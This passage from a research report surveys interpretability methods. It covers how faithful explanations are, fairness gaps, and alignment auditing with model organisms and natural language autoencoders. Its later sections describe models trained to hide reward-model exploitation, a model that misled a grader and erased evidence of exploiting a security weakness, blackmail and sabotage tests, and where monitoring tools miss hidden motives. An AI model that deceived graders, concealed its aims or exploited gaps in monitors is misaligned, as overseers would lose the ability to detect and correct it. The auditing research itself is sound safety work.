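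Overlap also rose with the model's confidence, but only weakly across all findings (a correlation of 0.29). Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use when the model is confident. However, this calculation included the model's mistakes. When a model reports a finding that isn't there, the map has no marking to overlap with and scores zero, however faithful it is. Some of the correlation may therefore arise only because confident predictions are more often right.

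Newer medical evaluations report better agreement, but some of their tests are easier. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM reached an average IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 91% on 912 images. The study reports only about three to five cases in which the map missed a lesion or highlighted it too weakly, typically because the lesion was under 3 millimetres wide or low in contrast. That count uses a much looser standard than the hit rate, which implies that the map's highest point fell outside the marked lesion in about 80 images.

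Clinicians reviewed 100 saliency maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, and found that 95% at least partly matched the expected abnormality. All 100 came from correct diagnoses, so the review left out the cases where a doctor would most need a map to reveal a mistake.

### Failures of language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, did study mistakes. They collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 language models on four standard benchmarks. For each one they could analyse, they took the first wrong token and a correct alternative, and calculated

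Δ = model's score for the wrong token − its score for the correct one

They then used a modified gradient method to divide Δ among the input tokens. In one case, the user had forbidden commas, but the smallest model wrote one anyway. In its map, the word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against writing a comma, while in a larger model's map it clearly did.

On the instruction-following, agent and coding benchmarks, the saliency map alone revealed a likely cause in most of the cases analysed. On mathematics, many failures remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the model's layers. For example, one model correctly calculated that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4, then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The cause probably lies in how the model did the arithmetic, which a map over the input can't show.

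Two of the researchers judged whether each map revealed a cause, so the success rate depends partly on what looked plausible to them. A deletion test gives some independent support, because masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens typically stopped the model from preferring the wrong token.

The larger gap is in the failures that were left out. The analysis included a failure only if replacing a single wrong token put the model back on course and the model had clearly preferred that token to the right one. Only about a fifth of failures qualified overall, ranging from 17% to 41% by benchmark. Even a perfect method would have explained only that fifth, and the rest may include many errors that build up over several steps.

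### Gaps between groups of people

An average fidelity can hide a poorly explained group of people, just as an average FVU can hide a poorly explained group of tokens. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity separately by sex or race on four datasets. These are the results for LIME, in percentage points:

| Model predicts | Groups | Average gap between groups, logistic regression | Average gap between groups, neural network | Worst group's shortfall from the overall average, neural network |
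|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Gaps were small for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear surrogate suits a nearly linear model. For neural networks, they ranged from negligible to very large.

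The income figures also show which group got worse explanations. With two groups, the worse group's shortfall from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the people. Here the shortfall (6.9) is about a third of the gap (20.6), so the worse-explained group made up about two thirds of the people. Men are about two thirds of this dataset, so LIME must have approximated the model less well for them. Balagopalan and colleagues also report that the worst-explained group isn't always the minority.

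SHAP had perfect fidelity and no fidelity gap when it used all the features, because its scores always add up to the model's output, even if they divide the credit incorrectly. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. The short explanations that people find easiest to read may therefore also have the most uneven fidelity.

One likely cause is that the other features often reveal a person's group. When Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the intensive-care data to ten features that revealed almost nothing about sex, the gaps fell to 0.6 points or less for surrogates that approximate the whole model. Retraining LIME's surrogates with more weight on the examples they had got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets.

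Dai and colleagues found gaps less consistently. They made 162 comparisons between groups across six explanation methods and found 30 statistically significant differences. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold. Eleven of the 30 were differences only in how many features an explanation used, which may correctly reflect a model that relies on more features for one group. Another eleven came from the noise test of fidelity, and seven of those were for neural networks.

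Dhaini and colleagues extended this work to text, testing six explanation methods on GPT-2 and four models related to BERT, an older Google language model. Some of their tests used pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". Every method sometimes showed significant gender gaps in faithfulness, stability and complexity, even when the researchers trained the model only on balanced data. They conclude that the gaps come mainly from the explanation methods.

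The model could still contribute to differences in explanation scores between male and female sentences when its task is to identify gender. It might rely on female words and answer "male" when there are none. Deleting "he" would then barely change its answer, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would score poorly on the deletion test for male sentences. This could happen even with balanced training data.

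### Readable rules for some, a black box for others

Some models build unequal explanation into their design. A hybrid interpretable model decides some cases by readable rules and sends the rest to a black box. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It applies the first rule that fits:

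1. No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no.
2. More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: predict yes.
3. One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no.
4. Anyone else: use a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

No one under 24 can get a readable decision from this model, since all three rules require a higher age.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure such differences as follows:

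coverage of a group = members whose cases the rules decide ÷ all members

interpretability coverage disparity (ICD) = highest group coverage − lowest group coverage

Suppose the rules decide 700 of 1,000 cases in group A and 150 of 500 in group B. Coverage is 70% for A and 30% for B, so the ICD is 0.40. Overall coverage is 57%, which doesn't show the difference between the groups. The ICD doesn't depend on whether the decisions are correct.

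Researchers tested four ways of building hybrid models on data about reoffending, income and employment, and compared coverage by age, gender and race. Because many models can be about equally accurate, they retrained each setup on 1,000 random resamples of the data and kept the models within about 1% of the reference accuracy. In several cases, the difference in coverage between groups (ICD) came close to 1, so the rules made the decision for nearly everyone in one group and almost no one in another. On the reoffending data, one method generally gave African-American defendants less coverage than other defendants.

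The ICD was usually highest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. This pattern is partly arithmetic. With two groups of equal size, the ICD can't exceed 0.2 if the rules decide only 10% of cases, but it can reach 1 if they decide half.

Individuals can also get a readable decision more or less by luck. If *F* is the share of the equally accurate models whose rules cover a person, Jabbar Zare and colleagues define arbitrariness as

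1 − 2 × |*F* − ½|

A person covered by half the models scores 1, and one covered by 90% of them scores 0.2. Arbitrariness was also highest when the rules and the black box both decided many cases.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules whose ICD on the training data exceeded a limit, typically 0.05. The ICD then fell substantially on new data too. Accuracy dropped slightly in some settings and rose in others, and the models needed at most a few more rules. Arbitrariness hardly changed, but error rates often became more equal between groups. In the models with the highest coverage, tightening the limit from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced one method's average gap in true positive rates from about 0.25 to 0.18.

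ICD can fall without any gain for the worse-off group, because a model can also equalise coverage by sending more of the better-off group to the black box. The two methods limit this by requiring the rules to decide a minimum share of all cases. No one has yet tested whether more coverage helps people understand decisions about them.

### Borrowers without a credit history

Lenders in East Africa often have to assess thin-file borrowers, who have little or no credit record. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, study a model that starts with a readable logistic regression and adds an opaque machine-learned correction. They measure how readable each prediction is by

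*ρ* = *p* ÷ (*p* + |correction|)

where *p* is the logistic regression's probability. They class a prediction as "ML-driven" if *ρ* is below 0.7 and fully interpretable if it is at least 0.9.

Kanziga and colleagues studied a model that predicted who had a bank account, using data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. They used bank accounts as a stand-in for lenders' choices because they found no suitable public data on African loan defaults. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get an ML-driven prediction. People with at most primary education were 32 points more likely to get one than people with more education, and Ugandans were 22 points more likely than Kenyans. There was almost no gap between men and women.

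The formula may have caused part of these gaps. Suppose the correction is 0.05 for two people, and the logistic regression gives one an 80% chance of having an account and the other a 5% chance. Then *ρ* is 0.94 for the first and 0.50 for the second, so only the second prediction counts as ML-driven. If the model predicted who lacks an account instead, the probabilities would be 20% and 95%, and *ρ* would be 0.80 and 0.95, so the second person would have the more readable prediction.

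Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that *ρ* favours high probabilities and depends on which outcome counts as positive. If rural and less educated people are less likely to have accounts, the formula would classify more of their predictions as ML-driven even if the correction were the same size for everyone. Repeating the analysis with the outcomes reversed would show how much of each gap remains.

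### Are the poorly explained cases the high-stakes ones?

Some of the findings that saliency maps explain poorly are probably dangerous. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on lung lesions, and a small lung lesion can be an early cancer. But Saporta and colleagues compared the maps with the size and shape of findings, not with how dangerous they were, and Grad-CAM also did badly on support devices, which are not a disease.

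When Kanziga and colleagues applied their model to loan defaults in Taiwan, the riskiest borrowers got the most interpretable predictions, and 69.5% of the borrowers in the fully interpretable group defaulted. They note that this follows partly from the formula, in which a high predicted risk raises *ρ*. An explanation may matter more to a borrower with a borderline application. The model gives its opaque correction the most weight when the logistic regression is least certain, at a probability of 50%, so a lender with a cut-off near 50% would rely on the correction most in borderline cases.

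The claim that unequal explanations lead to unequal decisions is still mostly an assumption. Dai and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical doctor who uses a faulty model. The doctor can see the faults in the model's explanations for men but not in those for women, and so distrusts the model only for men. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who uses a model and its explanations to judge applicants. Larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions, and they estimate that more than 200 of about 60,000 applications a year would get the wrong decision as a result. They took the officer's responses to good and bad explanations from experiments on a different task, and say the result needs to be tested with real users.

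## What auditors found and missed with partial tools

Auditors have used partial tools to uncover planted motives, faulty training data and a model's attempt to mislead its grader. But the tools' failures follow patterns. An auditor may be able to read a secret at one layer or token but not at another, and tools that expose planted behaviour have so far been little help in explaining behaviour that arose on its own.

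### Audit games

In an audit game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator tries to find it without knowing what it is. The trained model is called a model organism. Researchers repeat the search with different tools to measure how much each one helps.

In an early auditing game at Anthropic, four human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective through a small set of training documents that revealed it. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

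A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the investigation to AI agents, which can repeat it many times. One of their agents uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models by holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, without looking inside the models.

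On the model from the human game, the agents found the objective with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the incriminating documents, but failed with one whose training text left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was little more than a complicated way to search for the documents. An auditor of a real model might have no such documents to include in the SAE's training text, because they could be extremely rare or the behaviour might not come from any particular ones.

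### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a dictionary. Its two language models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation *x* in place of a word and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens, from which the reconstructor calculates an activation *R*(*z*). Training minimizes

loss = mean of ‖*x* − *R*(*z*)‖²

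with every activation scaled to the same length. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that led to a smaller error.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. This brought the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the finished NLAs left 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained.

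The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, but some evidence suggests they can capture information the model uses. In one test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of one token and added the resulting change in the reconstructed activation to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change.

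### The search for a hidden motive

For their main audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this.

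An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Noticing a habit, such as the chocolate, was not enough.

The NLA and the SAE in this audit were trained only on generic text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the NLA won 12 to 15% of the time without seeing any of the model's training data. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found that the NLA described this as a known reward-model bias.

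That is an improvement, but at least 85% of the investigations still failed. If each investigation independently had a 13% chance of success, ten would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. An auditor of a real model would then have to identify the correct report among the ten.

The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but it helped them connect a habit to the motive behind it. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, the NLA didn't raise their win rate, because a search for "reward model" turned up the Oxford study almost immediately. When they could also search data from later training, they mostly searched there instead, and the NLA raised their win rate.

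The SAE had the opposite gap, with latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. This fits the rule that dictionaries gain latents for common concepts first, since generic text contains many recipes and very little about errors in reward models.

The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held information from the Oxford documents. The verbalizer might therefore have been recalling the study instead of reading it from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the NLA had this implicit knowledge, and think it may have learned during training to express the model's knowledge.

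*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a test without this problem. It applies NLAs to models that researchers fine-tuned, after the NLAs were trained, to hint at a secret word without saying it, so the NLAs could not have learned the words during training. On identical prompts, the descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12 to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, so the words must have come from the activations.

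### Readable at one token and missing at the next

In the reward-model audit, the hidden motive appeared most often at the Assistant token, a marker that opens the model's turn. Whether it appeared also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but not this motive.

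The choice of layer gave the agents an advantage that a real auditor might not have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier layer because previous research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Their general evaluations of NLAs used the two-thirds point. An auditor who used that layer would probably have found the chocolate but not the motive behind it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on Qwen3-8B. Its descriptions named a secret word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else. For six of the secret words, the descriptions were more reliable when the NLA was given activations from an earlier layer, even though it had been trained only on layer 24. Giving the NLA activations from 28 layers at once improved the results for these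 words.

Other hidden information is spread more evenly across tokens. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions of each token in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention.

Because of this difference, a method that saves auditors time on long transcripts can suit one kind of secret and hide another. The method is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. Wider averages made the NLA steadily worse on the secret words, because they diluted the few informative tokens. On the inventions, they helped until the stretch became longer than the invented passage.

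The same can happen within a single answer. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An auditor who skipped that token would have missed the references to deception.

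### Suspicion that the model put into words

The clearest miss came from a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail. In the fictional scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Auditors want to know whether a model suspects that such a scenario is a test, because it may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description of any of these tokens referred to an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. It flagged 26% of transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations from claude.ai.

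On the blackmail test, however, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it might be in a test. One reason is that the responses ran to thousands of tokens and the statement took up only a few, so the random sample usually missed it. But even at tokens right next to the statement, the descriptions gave no sign that the model suspected a test, so reading more tokens might not have been enough.

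Researchers found this miss only because the model had written down its suspicion. When a model doesn't do that, they can't count how often an NLA misses the suspicion. They can still check whether measured awareness changes in the expected direction, and it did. It rose when researchers pushed the activations towards awareness, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these results show some internal state that tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. That is weaker than showing that the model believes it is being tested, or that the belief changes what it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

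### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text, which researchers call confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for finer details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Auditors can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is thinking that way.

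In a later experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, researchers tested whether a high FVE means that descriptions are trustworthy. They trained one NLA normally and started another from deliberately false summaries. The two reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims to be true of the text, and 0.7% of the second's. The normal NLA's share of true claims had fallen from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

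This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word contributes a lot to the reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and the Opus NLA was far more accurate. Still, the result resembles Korznikov and colleagues' finding that SAEs can explain most of the variance while missing most of the true directions.

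When every summary included the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", training removed it from the descriptions within 100 steps because it used up space without helping the reconstructor. Irrelevant opinions in the summaries therefore seem less dangerous than false statements about the text.

Bazzani and Mossing found that more training can also make an NLA less useful. One evaluation tested whether descriptions revealed the method behind a mathematical answer, and another tested whether they revealed the period in which a book was written. Scores on both rose early in training and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help rebuild the activation may replace details useful to an auditor. In a separate experiment, rewarding true claims during a short final stage of training made the descriptions substantially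 more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

### Chat, prompts and internal tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues compared many more tools on many more behaviours. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Each model learned its behaviour either from documents describing it or from example conversations, then received one of two kinds of training not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

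| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write many varied prompts, and they use no information from inside the model being audited. Without those prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activation into the words it would predict, gave little benefit on any type of model.

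But an average can hide a tool's usefulness as well as gaps in its coverage. One model was trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. Agents with ordinary chat discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts, while agents with an SAE discovered it in 8, after seeing latents related to AI governance and criticism of government. Several other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each. None of the internal tools helped agents discover another behaviour, in which the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Agents discovered it by having the model write the user's messages, because it invented users who worked at Anthropic.

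A tool can also distract an agent from what it would otherwise have found. With Petri's summaries, agents detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But they detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 without them. Agents who read the summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue theories taken from Petri.

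The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. When models had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, internal tools raised agents' success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, agents using internal tools did slightly worse than agents using ordinary chat. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool improved success on them by more than 2.1 percentage points. Current tools might therefore help auditors least with dangerous models that are skilled at concealment.

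### Biases about patients

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) asked whether a tool's usefulness depends on the bias an auditor is looking for. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An agent then investigated 163 models that had learned their bias well, and a judge scored its conclusions from 1 to 5.

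With chat alone, the agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. The main reason seems to be how openly the models reasoned about each trait. When a model gave the biased answer, its written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, sex 44% of the time and age only 9% of the time. Across all the models, the correlation between this rate and the agent's success was 0.79.

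The age bias rarely appeared in the models' reasoning, so internal tools could have been most valuable there. All three tools tested helped with the race bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21 points. Steering made one age-biased model falsely state that a patient was taking lithium. The agent then looked for a bias about bipolar disorder and never tested age.

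With one race-biased model, by contrast, the Jacobian lens raised the score from 3.44 to 4.44. The lens estimates which words an activation makes more likely in the final output, and it listed "Asians" and "ethnicity" beside "minimal" and "smaller". The agent using the lens concluded that the model was underdosing Asian patients, while an agent that could only chat with the model had described the model's mistakes as generally unsafe.

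With chat alone, the agent used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so a more persistent agent might have done better on age. The training method also mattered. Race-biased models that had kept more of their medical knowledge produced more relevant words in the lens. Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with planted decision rules, and the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability.

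### From planted to natural behaviour

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect. A model trained to keep one secret tends to represent it even where nothing in the prompt suggests it, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that natural behaviours usually lack this giveaway, because something in the prompt causes them and the related concept doesn't seem out of place.

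When asked to explain some code, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names had caused the error, but a description that mentioned "max" and "min" would hardly have looked suspicious.

Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases from real conversations and turned them into predictions that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. An agent had to judge whether each prediction was true, from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations). On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, none of the tools helped. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the NLA's descriptions explicitly connected them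 for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

This is the best evidence so far that success in audit games may not carry over, but it tests a different skill. The agent was told the behaviour and had to identify its cause from a complete transcript, whereas in an audit game it has to discover what the behaviour is. A tool that is useless for identifying causes could still help an auditor notice something odd in a million transcripts, and Karvonen and colleagues agree that such scanning is a real use.

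Even with planted behaviours, broader changes are harder to detect than single secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The resulting descriptions revealed secret words and that the model was concealing them. When fine-tuning had made a model misbehave more generally, the agent reading the descriptions focused mostly on recurring formulaic text and rarely included the misbehaviour in its conclusions. It still did much better than an agent without access to the activations.

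Auditors have also found problems in models that nobody had deliberately corrupted. For example, they used an NLA to trace Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian to faulty training data. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. NLA descriptions referred to the line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader. An early version of the same model exploited a security weakness and removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report that the NLA descriptions characterised this as avoiding detection.

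It is less clear how much the NLA contributed to some of these finds. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the NLA paper to older Claude models without mentioning the causes. For each behaviour, including the Russian answers caused by faulty training data, the models named the right cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An auditor still has to work out which guess is right, which an NLA can help with. But these cases don't show it finding causes nobody would have thought of.

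They also don't show how many problems the audits missed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's full auditing process on five models. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their aims, so the result is weak evidence of how well the process would catch models that do conceal them.

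Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, which document the models' safety testing, use interpretability tools on questions where nobody can check the answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic includes caveats with most of these examples about how far to trust the tools. These caveats help readers discount false alarms but don't let them estimate how many real problems the tools missed.

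## What an audit can claim when coverage is partial

An auditor who searches a model and finds nothing can claim at most that the search would probably have found a problem of a certain kind and size if the model had one. To support that claim, the auditor has to estimate how often the tool misses such problems in the places where they might be.

### The chance of missing a sign

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model suspected that it was being tested. A share *p* of the tokens in a transcript carry a sign of this, and the tool shows the sign on such a token with probability *r*. The auditor reads *n* tokens, each chosen independently at random. Each one reveals the sign with probability *pr*, so the chance that none of them does is

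(1 − *pr*)^*n*

If 60 of 3,000 tokens carry the sign, *p* is 0.02. An auditor who reads 50 tokens with a perfect tool will miss the sign about 36% of the time (0.98^50). If the tool shows the sign on only half of the tokens that carry it, the auditor will miss it about 61% of the time (0.99^50). To reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, the auditor would have to read about 150 tokens with the perfect tool or 300 with the imperfect one.

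The same formula gives the size of problem that a negative finding can rule out. An auditor who sees no sign in *n* tokens can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/(*rn*). With 50 tokens and an *r* of 0.5, this limit is 12% of the transcript, or 360 of the 3,000 tokens. Finding nothing in such a search is therefore very weak evidence against a suspicion that shows on only 60 tokens.

Reading more tokens also produces more false alarms. If the tool wrongly shows the sign on 1% of innocent tokens, an auditor who reads 50 of them has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, and one who reads 300 has a 95% chance. The auditor could require the sign to appear on several nearby tokens before counting it, but that lowers *r*.

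### Low recall where the signs are

The *r* in the formula is the tool's recall on the tokens that carry the sign, which can be much lower than its average recall. Suppose recall averages 80% in tests on many kinds of text, but is 10% on the only kind where the sign appears. Using the average, the auditor who reads 50 tokens would calculate a 45% chance of missing the sign, when the actual chance is 90%.

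If *r* is zero there, reading every token won't help. That may have happened in the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4.6, where the NLA's output showed no sign of suspicion even at tokens next to where the model openly stated its suspicion.

The formula also assumes that the tool's failures on different tokens are independent. Suppose instead that a tool can read half of all secrets at every token that carries them, and the other half at none. Its average *r* is 0.5, as before:

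| Tokens read | Chance of a miss if failures are independent | Chance of a miss if the tool fails on whole secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 68% |
| 150 | 22% | 52% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% |

More sampling can't reduce the chance of a miss below 50%, because half of the secrets are invisible to the tool. This is an extreme case, but whenever *r* varies from one secret to another, using the average *r* in the formula underestimates the chance of a miss.

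A second tool helps most if it fails on different secrets. Two tools that each miss 30% of secrets will together miss 9% if their failures are independent, but still 30% if they fail on the same ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) offers some evidence on how similar the failures are. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They then trained detectors on easy questions with the first set of names, and tested whether the detectors could pick out the faulty-rule cases among harder questions.

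Detectors that used activations did well on the same datasets and layers, and badly on the same ones. The scores of a detector using raw activations had a correlation of 0.99 with those of one that counted unfamiliar SAE latents, but only 0.60 with those of one that used attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the model affected the answer. Attribution-based detectors did slightly better in some cases where activation-based ones did no better than chance, but simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve the results. These correlations compare scores for whole datasets, so two detectors with similar scores might still catch different inputs.

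### What the report should state

An audit report should therefore give separate results for each region, as in this invented example:

| Region | Share of tokens | Content FVU | Planted cases found | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 80% | 0.20 | 36 of 40 | 400 |
| Code | 15% | 0.25 | 14 of 20 | 75 |
| Russian chat | 5% | 0.50 | 1 of 20 | 25 |

Average recall, weighted by each region's share of tokens, is 83%, but this average doesn't show how much recall differs between regions. If the auditor found nothing in English chat, the results would rule out, with 95% confidence, a sign on more than about 0.8% of the English tokens. The same result in Russian chat would rule out almost nothing, because even if every Russian token carried the sign, a tool with 5% recall would find nothing in 25 tokens 28% of the time. The auditor can make a claim about English and should state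 in the report that it makes none about Russian.

Researchers can measure content FVU everywhere, including in regions where nobody has planted cases. It can't replace the column of planted cases, though, because the latents or descriptions of a well-reconstructed activation may still not reveal the sign. The report should also specify which measure the auditor used and at which token positions, since Noël's results show that changing the positions alone can create a difference. Where the regions are groups of people, the report should include the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups.

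The worst region's score needs careful interpretation because it may be low by chance. Suppose an auditor divides the text into 100 regions, each with a true recall of 80%, and plants ten cases in each. There is a 96% chance that at least one region will score 50% or lower. The auditor should choose the regions before seeing the results, report the number of planted cases, and retest the worst region with new cases. With 1 success in 20, as in the Russian row, the true recall could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%.

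Recall on planted cases also probably overestimates recall on problems that arise naturally, because planted behaviours tend to be easier to detect. Auditors therefore shouldn't rely on the tool at all in regions where it misses most planted cases. Good recall is weaker evidence than poor recall, and the report should describe what was planted so that readers can judge how similar it is to the problem they are worried about.

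### Using high error as a flag

A tool that can't explain an activation may still show where the explanation has failed. Researchers can calculate an SAE's reconstruction error without understanding the activation, so an auditor could use high error to choose which tokens to study more closely with other methods. This is a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual activity inside a model without trying to explain it.

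Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, built a flag that combines reconstruction error with the activity of unusual latents:

score = ‖*x* − *Dh*‖² ÷ *s* + sum of *hᵢ* × log((1 − *qᵢ*) ÷ *qᵢ*)

Here *s* is the median error in training, *hᵢ* is the strength of latent *i*, and *qᵢ* is how often that latent was active in training. A latent that was active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one that was active 0.1% of the time adds 6.9 times its strength.

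The score was tested on a small GPT-2 model trained only on correctly spelled children's stories. With the threshold set two standard deviations above the average for normal text, the score flagged 99.8% of texts with typos in 80% of the words, and 2.3% of normal texts. Texts with typos in 20% of the words were harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.815. This means that a random misspelt text scored higher than a random normal one 81.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

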